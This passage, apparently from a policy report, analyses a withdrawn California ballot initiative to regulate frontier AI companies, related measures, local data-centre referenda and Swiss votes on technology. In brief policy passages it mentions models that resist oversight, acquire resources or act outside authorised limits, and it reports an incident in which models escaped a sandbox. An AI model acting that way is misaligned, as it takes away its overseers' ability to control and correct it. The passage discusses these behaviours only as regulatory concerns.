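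The temporary threshold was less well designed. Until the commission wrote its own, a model would have counted if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, could pass professional examinations in three of five fields, or could work on complex tasks for over 48 hours without human help. The commission would have had 180 days to open, and the temporary threshold would have expired 150 days after that, leaving about eleven months to write the law's most contested definition. California's privacy agency finished its automated-decision rules three years late. If the new commission had also missed its deadline, companies that had already registered would have stayed under the law, but no threshold would have applied to new companies, so they would have had no duties.

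The location test also left out any developer without a large Californian workforce, such as China's DeepSeek, and gave Californian companies a reason to move their researchers out of the state. A company had to give 90 days' notice before moving its main research operation out of California, which would have delayed the move but not prevented it.

### The seven commissioners

The governor would have appointed three commissioners, the attorney general two, and the Senate Rules Committee and the Assembly speaker one each. They would have served six-year terms and been removable only for cause, which is much stronger protection than members of the privacy agency's board have.

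Each of the seven commissioners needed expertise in at least one of six areas, including AI technology, AI safety, labour economics and corporate governance. The commission as a whole did not have to cover all six, so a governor and attorney general could have appointed only economists and governance specialists who had never trained an AI model.

To limit the revolving door, the draft barred anyone who had held a senior job at a covered company in the previous three years from serving as a commissioner, and it barred commissioners from working for one for five years after leaving. The draft let the commission pay its staff above normal state salaries, but the five-year ban would probably still have put off many of the best technical experts, who can earn far more at the companies.

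The rules on shareholdings contain an obvious mistake, because the draft has no general rule for someone with between $50,000 and $250,000 in a covered company. A person with more than that couldn't serve, and a person with less could, after disclosing the holding and standing aside from that company's cases.

### How a company would have expanded

Every covered company would have written a public "Protection Plan" for five kinds of harm: job losses, safety risks, loss of human control, threats to democracy, and concentration of power. Loss of control covered models that resist oversight, acquire resources by themselves or operate outside their authorised limits. The commission would then have certified companies whose plans matched the best practices that at least one comparable company was already using.

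A certified company that wanted to train or release a more powerful system only had to give 14 days' notice. An uncertified company had to give 45 days' notice, during which the commission could assess the likely harms and object. If the commission missed the deadline, the company could go ahead.

The commission could have delayed an uncertified company for up to 180 days, but only if a certified company had shown that better protection was feasible. For example, if one company monitored its internal AI agents around the clock and could shut them down in minutes, and a rival of similar size couldn't, the commission could have delayed the rival until it caught up. This would have rewarded the more careful company, which otherwise loses time to less careful ones.

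The draft barred the commission from delaying the whole industry, and from delaying any company for a weakness that every company shared. If no company monitored its agents, for example, the commission could not have delayed any of them for that. Matching the best company may be good enough for job losses or election interference. It is a poor rule for loss of control, where the main worry is that no company yet knows how to control a very capable model.

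The draft offered only emergency orders for that situation. The commission could have issued one on substantial evidence of catastrophic danger, imminent loss of control, or active circumvention of required safety controls. An order would have lasted 14 days, and the commission could have extended it by up to 60 more days after a hearing. It could therefore have held back a company for six months over a mediocre plan, but for only about ten weeks at a time over an imminent loss of control.

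The petition summary that signers would have read, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), made the commission's power seem broader than it was in the proposal. It said the commission could limit expansion if a company's safety plan was inadequate, but omitted the condition that a competitor had to have a better one.

### Where the drafting failed

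Some of the worst flaws are in clauses that limit the commission. Oldham or a chatbot probably added these to help the measure survive in court. One provided that "if projected harms do not materialize, obligations shall be reduced proportionately." That makes sense for a company that has prepaid for job losses that never happened. But under the same clause, a company that spent heavily to stop its models escaping, and succeeded, could have argued that the harm hadn't materialised and asked to spend less.

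Another clause prevented the commission from requiring changes to how a company trained its models, unless the training took place in California on Californian infrastructure or used data taken unlawfully from Californians. Companies do much of their largest training elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, has a very large data centre in Abilene, Texas. The draft also let companies meet their duties through measures that protected only Californian users, as long as Californians were equally safe. That could work for a chatbot's content filter, but a company can't contain an escaped model for Californians alone.

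States have to be careful because courts can strike down a state law that controls business in other states. The draft directed the commission to look for alternatives with less effect outside California. A lawyer might have added an exemption for measures that can't be applied state by state.

The draft also required a company's obligations to have an "essential nexus" with the harm it caused and to be "roughly proportional" to that harm. This language comes from US Supreme Court cases about conditions that officials attach to building permits. Companies could have asked a judge to reconsider proportionality from scratch each time. The constitution probably doesn't give AI companies that protection, so the measure would have needlessly given them a new way to challenge their obligations in court.

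The temporary definition of an expansion depended partly on outdated tests. One trigger was a 20 percent improvement on any of four benchmarks, all published in 2020 or 2021. By 2025 the leading models scored around 90 percent or more on them, and a model at 90 percent would have had to score 108 percent to meet the trigger. The commission could have named newer benchmarks, but until it did, this trigger would have had no effect. Other triggers were sounder, such as letting a system run for more than 24 hours without a human checking in, or removing existing safety measures.

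The draft did not make clear whether the commission could refuse permission outright. The definitions allowed it to create a "high-risk" class of expansions that needed approval, but the section on procedure gave it no way to refuse one and required at least one company to be free to proceed. Companies would have sued over this inconsistency.

The commission could have considered an emergency order after OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, because the models' escape from their sandbox fits Oldham's definition of lost control, which doesn't require anyone to be hurt. But the draft contains no general duty to report incidents, and a state official thought the breach fell outside Senate Bill 53's reporting rules. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed the breach voluntarily, the commission might have learned of it only from a whistleblower, to whom the draft offered 15 to 25 percent of any large penalty.

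### Penalties, money and later changes

A company that defied a delay or emergency order would have owed up to 20 percent of its Californian revenue for the period of the violation. A company with $2 billion a year in Californian sales could have owed $100 million for a three-month violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under Senate Bill 53. Executives who knowingly allowed violations would have faced personal penalties of up to $1 million each. Some deliberate offences, such as lying to the commission about a model's capabilities, would have carried two to six years in prison.

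Because the fine for defying an order was set at 20 percent of revenue, a laboratory with billions in investment but no revenue yet would have owed nothing, though its executives would still have faced personal penalties. The vetoed Senate Bill 1047 had avoided this problem by tying penalties to the cost of the computing used in training.

The California Legislative Analyst's Office estimated in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) that the commission and related enforcement would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and that the companies' fees and penalties would generally cover it. The draft capped each company's annual fees at 0.5 percent of its Californian revenue, up to $20 million. Four companies with $2 billion each in Californian revenue could have supplied $40 million, about four times the privacy agency's guaranteed budget, but the commission would have lost a quarter of its fee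 income if one of them had left.

The analyst also warned that companies might change their research or investment plans in California, which would affect tax revenue, and that the total cost depended partly on which provisions survived in court. The analysis covers the state's finances, not the conflicts between clauses.

Legislators could have strengthened the measure by a two-thirds vote, but any amendment that weakened enforcement or narrowed coverage would have needed a new popular vote. This rule would have prevented the kind of late cuts that companies won in Senate Bill 53, but it would also have made mistakes in the draft harder to fix. For instance, the draft defined anyone who owned more than 5 percent of a company as a "Covered Executive", so a passive investor who knew of a violation could have been liable for failing to prevent it. Removing that provision would arguably have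 weakened enforcement and therefore required a statewide election.

### Two companion proposals

Oldham filed a second measure on the same day, and Poornima Ramarao filed a third. Ramarao is the mother of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who publicly criticised the company before his death in 2024.

| | 25-0034 (Oldham) | 25-0033 (Oldham) | 25-0032 (Ramarao) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Large frontier developers with research in California | Large AI developers that are public benefit corporations or nonprofits | Research charities that convert to for-profit form or transfer major assets, and the companies that receive them |
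| Before expanding AI capabilities | Notice, with delay in limited cases | Commission's approval | Board's approval |
| Heaviest civil penalty | 20% of Californian revenue during the violation | 100% of annual revenue | At least the value of all the company's assets |
| Estimated yearly cost | Tens of millions | Tens of millions | Millions to tens of millions, possibly low hundreds of millions |
| Outcome | Withdrawn, February 2026 | Withdrawn, February 2026 | Too few signatures, August 2026 |

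OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies that commit to some public good alongside profit. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026) describes a commission that would have approved such companies' plans for keeping their promises and held yearly public competitions for better ideas. The commission would not have covered Google and Meta, which made no such commitment in their corporate form. A law like that discourages companies from making these promises.

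Ramarao's measure targeted OpenAI's restructuring. In October 2025 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that the state had secured concessions from the company on safety and the use of its charitable assets (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Ramarao's first text would have let a new board reverse any conversion since January 2024 (Ballotpedia, *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*). The amended version concentrated on enforcement, giving agreements like Bonta's the force of law. It also required independent directors and approval from the board, the Justice Department and a court for any change in terms (California Legislative Analyst's Office, *A.G. File No. 2025-032*, 2026).

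California's constitution forbids initiatives that give duties to a particular private corporation, so the drafters had to describe OpenAI rather than name it. The amended *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (Ramarao, 2026) covered nearly any research charity with Californian ties that transferred "substantial assets" to a for-profit business. A private university that moved a valuable set of patents into a start-up might have been covered. The first version had avoided this by covering only organisations with over $1 billion in assets and a stated mission of research for the public good.

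Ramarao had until 3 August to submit signatures, but the campaign didn't collect enough. On 14 August, *Failure of 2009, Related to Charitable Assets* (Hackeling, 2026) notified county officials that the petition had failed.

### OpenAI's complaints

OpenAI suspected that a rival or enemy was behind these measures. In July 2025 it had complained to the Fair Political Practices Commission, California's campaign finance regulator, about the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which later sponsored Ramarao's initiative. The company accused the coalition of breaking lobbying law and hiding ties to Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI over its restructuring, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). The regulator dismissed the complaint.

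After Oldham filed, the company looked into his background and complained again. It had found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic, and that his mother was a friend of, and past investor with, an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case to OpenAI. It also questioned whether he was connected to the coalition. Oldham replied that he and his stepsister hadn't been close for 20 years, that he had met the entrepreneur a few times a decade ago, and that he had never heard of the coalition.

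The theory that Anthropic was involved is weak. Oldham's measures would have regulated Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and Anthropic opposed them and denied involvement. The evidence for the suspected link with the coalition is slightly stronger. Oldham and Ramarao filed on the same day, and both Oldham's second measure and Ramarao's first text gave members of the public who submitted proposals a formal role in deciding how AI companies should fulfil their missions. It would be unusual for two strangers to have this idea at once, but people who worry about the same company can arrive at similar remedies, and chatbots may well suggest the same ones to different users.

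Oldham said he withdrew "due to threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". The conduct SFist describes, investigating him and complaining to a regulator, is legal but can still frighten someone without a lawyer. Other critics had made similar accusations. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the founder of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, described receiving a demand at his home for every message about OpenAI's governance and investors. OpenAI defended its subpoenas partly by noting that another recipient, the advocacy group Encode, had supported Musk's lawsuit.

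The pressure almost certainly didn't keep the measure off the ballot. Oldham said he had never meant it as a serious campaign and only wanted people to see the idea. But the pressure may have deterred other people from drafting measures, which would be a loss even if most such drafts are bad.

### Cost, anonymity and expertise

Money was the largest barrier. Oldham could file two measures for $4,000 in fees, but qualifying just one would have cost about $8 million at 2024 prices. Ramarao had a law firm, an organised sponsor and the full 180 days, and still fell short. Ballotpedia reported that the coalition's website carried an open letter asking Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and other rich people to pay for the campaign. A citizen proposal to regulate AI companies is therefore likely to need very rich backers, and the billionaires most interested in AI often have a stake in one of those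 companies. If Musk had paid, OpenAI's complaint about hidden rivals would have been hard to dismiss, because he runs a competing AI business.

OpenAI was right that voters should know who is behind a measure. California makes a campaign committee name its donors only once it starts raising money, so those rules reveal little about a newly filed draft. The state does publish the proponent's name and contact details, which exposes an individual citizen from the first day while a sponsor can stay unnamed. OpenAI benefited from the same arrangement when its lawyer, Thomas Hiltachk, filed its chatbot initiative as proponent. If the state required everyone who drafts or pays for a text to sign a declaration at filing, it would reveal any hidden funders and spare people like Oldham some of the suspicion.

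Lack of expertise did less damage to the overall design than one might expect, and more to the details. The adjustable threshold, the protected commissioners and the rule against weakening amendments are good solutions to problems in laws that professionals wrote. The failures were in how clauses interacted, where a chatbot's fluent legal prose is easiest to trust and hardest for a layman to check. The start date was also wrong, because the draft was to take effect the day after the vote, but since 2018 the state constitution has said that initiatives take effect five days after the secretary of state certifies the results.

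Ramarao's measure also had an overbroad definition, despite help from lawyers. Neither text had to get past a critic with the power to change it, as a bill does when committee staff and opponents review it. California's Legislative Counsel, which drafts bills for legislators, will help with an initiative if 25 voters ask, but only if the measure has a reasonable chance of reaching the ballot. A citizen without millions of dollars would struggle to meet that condition.

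## Local votes on data centres and surveillance in the United States

Oldham's measure would have needed 546,651 signatures to reach the ballot. Residents of Grove City, Ohio, a suburb of Columbus, needed 1,677 to put a rule on data centres to a vote. Volunteers asked for signatures at ball fields and outdoor film nights. Data centres house the computers on which companies train and run AI models, and votes about them were by far the most common popular votes connected with AI in 2026.

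### The count

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*).

| Measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Passed |
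| New zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Passed |
| Voter approval of large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers who seek tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Passed |
| Advisory question against data centres | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Advisory question in favour of data centres | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Failed |
| Rezoning of land to allow a data centre | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio | Failed |
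| Data centres as a permitted use of certain land | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada | Failed |
| Village's terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Failed |
| Extra review of certain developments | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Failed |

Harwood is the exception because voters there rejected a restriction. Other counts differ slightly. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio towns with outright bans, while Bonatesta lists three, probably because Bonatesta treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

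Nine of the 41 measures were advisory. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that nearly 80 percent of voters in Joliet, Illinois, said the council should not approve data centres for AI, and that at least 74 percent voted against them in each of four townships in Madison County. Joliet's council may still approve a data centre despite the vote.

All six local votes earlier in the year also went against data centres. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to limit subsidies for large developments. In August, 87 percent of voters in Wrightstown, Wisconsin, opposed data centres in an advisory vote, after they learned that local leaders had already talked to a developer. In December, Clarksville, Arkansas, was due to hold two votes on bonds for data centres, and Mandan, North Dakota, was due to vote on a ban.

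A score of 46 out of 47 overstates how unpopular data centres are, because towns mostly vote on them when a developer has proposed one nearby and enough residents have signed a petition against it. But polls suggest that the dislike extends beyond those towns. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building more.

### Grove City's approval rule

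Headwaters, a Texas developer, wanted to build a data centre on about 310 acres at the edge of Grove City. The land was in Pleasant Township, which had adopted a moratorium in February 2026, but under the plan the city would annex the land and so gain the power to decide. Two of the main campaigners, Jen Belt and Patty Spillman, could not sign the petition or vote on it because they lived outside the city, although Spillman's farm is across the road from the site.

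Grove City's council had already voted six to one for a 12-month pause and a task force to write requirements. The campaigners wanted a measure that would outlast the pause, so they drafted a city charter amendment. They explained how it works on a local podcast, The Grove Guys' *Special Bonus*.

The amendment applies to any proposal that covers at least 50 acres, draws at least 20 megawatts of electricity or uses at least 500,000 gallons of water a day. The city's law director decides whether a project that meets any of these conditions is heavy industry. A housing estate of 60 acres would meet the first condition, but the law director would not class it as heavy industry. Residents have 30 days to appeal the director's decision to the council. If the project counts as heavy industry, the developer must hold public information sessions and pay to put the question on the ballot. The normal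 approval process begins only after a yes vote.

The developer also has to keep to what voters approved. A data centre approved at 25 megawatts would report its power use every quarter, and would need a second vote if it reached 27.5 megawatts, 10 percent above the limit. The city must try to arrange a joint vote with the neighbouring township. If that fails, township residents can still give their opinion, but it won't count in the same way.

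The three triggers work well together because a developer can't avoid a vote by improving on just one measure. A data centre that recycled nearly all its cooling water would still need a vote if it drew 20 megawatts, and the campaigners expected this one to draw 250 to 300. The appeal is the weak point, because the council makes the final decision on whether a project is heavy industry. A council that wanted a data centre could try to classify it as something else.

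Belt said the group had avoided a ban partly because a ban invites legal trouble. In *Grove City approves Issue 28 to force votes on developments*, Geniusz (2026) nevertheless described the measure as designed to thwart data centres, which is fair given who wrote it and why. Opponents argued that it could also discourage other kinds of growth (Geniusz, 2026, *Grove City's Issue 28 seeks to prevent development*). A factory or warehouse company has to decide where to build long before it knows how a town will vote.

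The campaign started with little money. Its fundraising page, Protect Grove City, showed $485 from seven donors, but volunteers had handed out nearly 3,000 flyers and over 200 yard signs before the council met on 1 June. At the $15.08 per signature that California campaigns paid in 2024, a firm would have charged about $25,000 to collect the required signatures, which a determined neighbourhood could raise.

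Grove City's voters knew more about this site than about data centres in general. Some of the campaign's claims, such as the expected water use, were solid enough to check. Others were weak, including a warning that sound too low to hear would affect neurodivergent people. Still, voters were deciding whether they wanted a say over a large building they would drive past, which is much easier to judge than a clause on automated decisions.

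Only another popular vote can change the charter amendment, but a court could still strike it down. Bricker's *Citizen-initiated charter amendment results in costly penalty for city* describes such a case in Powell, another Ohio city, where citizens passed a charter amendment to stop a mixed-use development that the council had approved in 2013. After three years of litigation, a federal court ruled the amendment unenforceable.

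### Janesville and Port Washington

Janesville's vote concerned a single site, where General Motors built cars from 1919 to 2008. The city took ownership of the empty site in 2025 to get it redeveloped. Viridian Partners proposed an $8 billion campus of 11 buildings that would draw 800 megawatts, according to Ballotpedia's *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative* (2026).

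The group No Janesville Data Center petitioned for an ordinance requiring a popular vote before the city can lease, sell or transfer the undeveloped land, or approve building on it, for any project costing more than $450 million. If voters reject a plan, a new one needs another vote. The clerk certified 3,927 signatures, 12 more than the group needed.

In February the council voted unanimously to put the question on the November ballot. City officials warned that it might break state law and bring lawsuits, according to Wisconsin Radio Network's *Residents petition for former GM site sent to November ballot*. Some residents complained that the nine-month delay would let the city push the project through first, but the proposal collapsed before the election. The ordinance passed with 62.82 percent of the vote in unofficial results (Schulz, 2026, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data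 Centers, Part of National Wave*).

The case for building was stronger in Janesville than in Grove City, where the developer wanted open land. Cleaning up Janesville's old factory site will cost about $30 million, and Viridian was the first to offer to pay for it. A local official of the electricians' union told PBS that he would love to see the site add to the tax base and employ people again. The city published a page of facts about the proposal, and opponents of the measure put up a billboard. After the vote, the Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce said that almost no other American community requires a referendum on land development, so companies would go elsewhere.

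Supporters answered that the city had been slow to listen to them. They also have a stronger claim to a vote than residents in most planning disputes, because the city owns the land. Requiring residents' consent before the city sells its most important property is a smaller step than requiring it before a farmer sells a field.

Port Washington's ordinance, which passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371, requires voters to approve any "tax incremental district" with a base value or project costs above $10 million. In these districts, Wisconsin cities pay for roads, pipes or incentives at the start and recover the money from the extra property tax that the development brings in. The ordinance came too late for the $15 billion Vantage campus already under construction there, which expects $458 million in tax benefits, according to the news site NOTUS.

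In Port Washington, the Milwaukee business association and others sued to block the ballot measure, while residents sued over the Vantage subsidy. The residents' complaint (Great Lakes Neighbors Incorporated, 2026) challenges the city's reasoning that the developer needed public money because it could build somewhere else. Under Wisconsin's rules, a city must show that a project wouldn't happen without the subsidy. If a developer's threat to leave is enough to show that, almost any large company can pass the test.

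### Getting on the ballot

Many petitions never reached a vote, often because local officials or courts stopped them. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the charter didn't allow a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned against a data centre ordinance they thought was too weak. The council repealed it instead of holding the vote, which left the town without a data centre ordinance until the council passed another.

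Ohio's Supreme Court has ruled more favourably for petitioners. It ordered the village of Ashville to submit a petition against the village's tentative agreement on two data centres and a gas power plant after the fiscal officer refused to forward it, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections*. Voters then rejected the agreement. The court also ordered the city of Trenton to hold a special election on a data centre ban, despite objections from the council and a company building a data centre there, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*.

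No attempt at a statewide vote on data centres succeeded. California's Proposition 45, which would have sped up reviews for many kinds of project, came closest to the subject. In Ohio, a group called Conserve Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centres with a peak load above 25 megawatts. Henry explained in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* that this would rule out most modern ones. The attorney general cleared the petition on 26 March, leaving 97 days to collect 413,487 valid signatures. The group had 76,626 signatures when it gave up on the 2026 ballot, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026). It now aims for 2027.

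After the statewide petition failed, Conserve Ohio helped residents file local versions that kept its wording and changed the place names, the Columbus outlet Matter News reported. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury all adopted the 25-megawatt limit in November. Reusing a text spares volunteers the cost of a lawyer and some of the drafting errors that sank parts of Oldham's proposal, but any legal flaw in the original is now in several towns' laws.

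In June, leaders of Ohio's legislature tried to pass a bill that would have capped data centres' local tax breaks at 50 percent, regulated their water use and created a separate electricity rate for them, which a town can't do by itself. The bill died because House members objected to extending a sales tax exemption, according to WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026).

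### Facial recognition and licence plates

A few local votes have dealt with AI systems directly. In November 2021 voters in Bellingham, Washington, approved a citizen initiative that bars the city from buying or using facial recognition, which matches faces in photographs or video against a database, and software that predicts where crime will happen or who will commit it. In November 2026 voters also rejected automated licence-plate readers, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. These cameras, whose best-known supplier is Flock, photograph passing cars, and software records each plate with the time and place so that police can later search for where a car has been.

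These measures come closer to regulating AI than a limit on a data centre's power use does, because they forbid a particular use of it. Voters can understand that use without knowing how the software works, and they don't have to set an error rate or define a frontier model. The rule won't go out of date when accuracy improves, since many opponents object to the tracking even if it's accurate.

A city's ban on buying or using a system binds only the city. In Bellingham, the county sheriff, federal agents and shops can still use facial recognition as far as state and federal law allow. The supplier loses one customer and doesn't have to change its product. A city ban may be enough for police surveillance, since the police are the people residents most want to restrain, but it would do nothing about a chatbot or a model that a company sells nationwide.

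### Whether the votes slow AI

Local votes on data centres concern land, electricity, water and public money. None of the 41 November measures sets rules for what an AI model may do, how its developer tests it or who is responsible for harm it causes, and none limits which models a data centre can run.

The limits also allow a lot of computing. If each AI chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts, a data centre just under Ohio's usual 25-megawatt limit could hold about 16,700 of them. If each chip does 10^15 operations a second, together they would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's frontier law, in about ten weeks. Developers prefer much larger sites, but a town that adopted the limit hasn't ruled out frontier training even within its borders.

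The industry argues that towns hurt themselves by restricting data centres. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Ohio's public broadcasters that a moratorium makes a place look unpredictable, and that developers were already moving from central Ohio to parts of the state that wanted the investment (WYSU, 2026). Data centres bring construction work and property tax, and a town that turns one away may not get another investment instead.

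If Diorio is right about where developers go, the votes move AI development without slowing it much. Models can be trained far from their users, so a company can choose any site with enough power, including one in another state or country. Moving takes time, and a six-month delay matters to companies that release several models a year, but a developer that expects opposition can guard against this by preparing several sites at once.

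Trade groups have an interest in telling towns that investment will leave, and so far most of the evidence for this is their own claims. A better test would be to follow each blocked project, perhaps starting with Viridian's 800-megawatt project, and record whether the developer built the same capacity elsewhere and how much later.

Residents object to higher electricity bills and pollution, and mostly aren't trying to slow AI. Mahoney (2026) notes in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that Black environmental organisers have campaigned on the same issues for years. Grove City's campaigners also worried about wells running dry, constant humming, and a 2025 state law that, by their account, lets a data centre build its own power plant without the city's consent. Many were angry that officials had negotiated before telling anyone. Belt wanted Grove City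 to "have a say in what comes here".

Moving a data centre elsewhere solves only some of these problems. If Headwaters builds in another county, Spillman keeps her view and her well water. But if the new site is on the same regional grid, the data centre still adds to demand there, so Grove City's households could face higher electricity prices and also lose the tax revenue.

The votes may have more influence as an expression of opinion. Miller's roundup cited a nationwide poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote, but the question combined the two, so the result can't show which one people had in mind. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres central to a successful Senate campaign and called the incumbent "the face of data centers". Legislators who ignored 21 votes in their own state would be taking a risk.

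A statewide data centre ban would be much harder to avoid than a town's, because developers would have to leave Ohio instead of moving to the next township. Ohio ranks fifth among the states in data centre projects. Conserve Ohio still needs more than 330,000 valid signatures to put the ban to voters in 2027.

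## Swiss votes on technology, and the European Citizens' Initiative

In Switzerland, 100,000 signatures can force a national vote on changing the constitution. That is less than a quarter of the number Conserve Ohio needs for its statewide ban. Swiss voters have voted on genetically modified crops and electronic identity, and campaigners are now collecting signatures for an amendment that covers companies whose AI systems generate content.

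### Two ways to force a vote

The Swiss popular initiative is a ballot initiative that can only amend the constitution. A committee of 7 to 27 voters writes the text and has 18 months to collect signatures. An optional referendum on a new law or certain treaties needs 50,000 signatures in 100 days. Eight of the 26 cantons (Switzerland's states) can also demand one, according to *Eidg. Volksbegehren*, a guide from the Federal Chancellery, which administers both procedures.

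A Swiss initiative needs about 180 valid signatures a day and a referendum 500, while an initiative statute in California needs about 3,000. Relative to the number of voters, California requires signatures about four times as fast as a Swiss initiative does. Swiss volunteers can therefore do more of the work, but committees with money regularly hire professional collectors. Municipalities check that each signer can vote, but they have no specimen signatures to compare. After reports of suspected forgery increased, the Chancellery tightened its own checks in 2024, and it now passes suspicious sheets to federal prosecutors.

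The committee also writes the initiative's title. The Chancellery can reject a misleading title but, unlike California's attorney general, doesn't write a neutral summary for signers.

A Swiss initiative passes only if it wins a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. Six cantons have half a vote each, so there are 23 cantonal votes and an initiative needs 12. In November 2020, 50.7 percent of voters approved an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage abroad, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. A law challenged by referendum needs only a majority of voters.

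Parliament can't edit an initiative, but it can put a rival amendment on the same ballot, called a direct counter-proposal. It can also pass an ordinary law, called an indirect counter-proposal, which takes effect if the sponsors withdraw the initiative or voters reject it. On 8 March 2026 voters decided on an initiative about cash and a direct counter-proposal to it. The Bundeskanzlei's *Erläuterungen des Bundesrates*, the official booklet for voters, presented the two as a single item.

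In such a vote, people can approve both texts, and a third question asks which they prefer if both pass. If 52 percent of voters prefer the initiative but 60 percent of cantons prefer the counter-proposal, officials add each text's two percentages, and the counter-proposal wins by 108 to 92. Asking people who like both texts which one they want is a better rule than California's, under which OpenAI's first chatbot measure could have cancelled a stricter one simply by getting more yes votes.

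The procedure is also slow. Parliament has two and a half years from the day the sponsors hand in their signatures to make its recommendation, plus another year if it is working on a counter-proposal. The government then has ten months to hold the vote.

### Bills written with a referendum in mind

Opponents challenge only about 7 percent of the laws that are open to a referendum, partly because the government and parliament bargain in advance with anyone who could collect 50,000 signatures. The Swiss political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued in 1970 that the referendum had in this way turned the country's politics into a system of negotiation.

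Much of the bargaining happens during the consultation, when the government publishes a draft and invites cantons, parties, companies and associations to comment. The draft law on large online platforms and search engines has just completed this stage. According to ICTjournal's *Réseaux sociaux* (2026), 136 responses were favourable or fairly favourable and 53 were not. Google and Meta rejected the draft, and Microsoft mostly opposed it. Three parties in parliament also opposed it, at least in part. One of them was the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP), the largest party, which could easily force a referendum.

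In October 2026 the Federal Council, the seven-member national government, announced that it would strengthen the protection of minors by requiring very large platforms to assess the risks to them and by banning advertisements that target them by profiling. The law will also cover AI-based search engines. But the government refused to extend it to services that reach less than 10 percent of the population (about 900,000 people), and it left out a ban on social media for minors, at least for now.

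The risk of a referendum can't explain all of this, since the government made concessions to the bill's supporters as well as its critics. But that risk gives every organised opponent some leverage at almost no cost. Uber, Lyft and DoorDash had to put $90 million into campaign accounts to make their threat of a ballot measure credible, whereas a Swiss association with enough members only has to mention a referendum in its consultation response.

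That leverage also explains why Swiss governments regulate cautiously. Supporters of a bill have no similar way to protect it, and campaigners who want more than parliament will give them need to launch an initiative.

### Genetically modified crops

In 1993 environmental and consumer groups submitted signatures for an initiative to ban genetically modified animals, patents on modified animals and plants, and the release of modified organisms into the environment. In June 1998, 66.7 percent of voters and every canton rejected it. Drug companies, which feared for their research, had funded a very expensive campaign against it, and scientists had marched in the streets. Switzerland had no national rules requiring campaigns to disclose their spending until 2022.

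Parliament helped defeat the initiative by promising to tighten existing rules, and that promise led to the Gene Technology Act of 2003. The sponsors lost badly but still influenced the law, though it was much milder than they had wanted.

The next initiative was much narrower. It proposed a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops and keeping genetically modified animals on Swiss farms, but did not restrict research or imported food. The government and parliament opposed it, but 55.7 percent of voters and every canton approved it on 27 November 2005.

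Researchers have surveyed Swiss citizens after federal votes since the 1970s, in a series long known as VOX, asking how they voted and why. In 1998 many no voters said they didn't want to hold back medical research. In 2005 yes voters mostly cited health and a general dislike of modified food. These answers don't prove what persuaded voters, because people often repeat the campaign's arguments when asked for their reasons. But they fit the difference between the two initiatives, since in 1998 voters had to weigh a possible cure for a disease against a possible danger, while the 2005 initiative cost shoppers nothing.

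Voters in 2005 could also form a reasonable view without judging the science or knowing how genetic modification works, because the question was whether farmers should wait before growing genetically modified crops.

Parliament extended the five-year ban by ordinary law before it ran out in 2010, at first to wait for a national research programme on modified plants. In 2012 the programme reported that it had found no evidence of harm to health or the environment. Parliament extended the ban again anyway, partly because few farmers wanted to grow the crops and few shoppers wanted to buy them. It has now extended the ban five times, most recently to the end of 2030.

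This history can be used to argue for or against a pause on some kind of AI development. Critics can say that a temporary ban became a 25-year one and outlived the uncertainty that justified it. Defenders can say that elected legislators decided on each renewal, and that opponents could have forced a referendum on any extension but never did.

The expiry date also made the rule easier to update. Since about 2012, scientists have been able to edit a plant's own genes without adding foreign ones, and Swiss law treats the edited plants as genetically modified. In 2025 the government proposed separate, looser rules for some of them, which it could do by ordinary bill because the ban was no longer in the constitution. If the sponsors had written a permanent ban on "genetically modified" crops into the constitution, loosening it might have required another national vote. A constitutional computing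 threshold for AI models would have the same problem, and would probably become outdated much sooner.

A farming ban is much easier to enforce than an AI ban, though, because inspectors can test fields and customs officers can stop seed shipments. If Switzerland banned training large models, people there could still use their phones to access models trained abroad.

### Two votes on electronic identity

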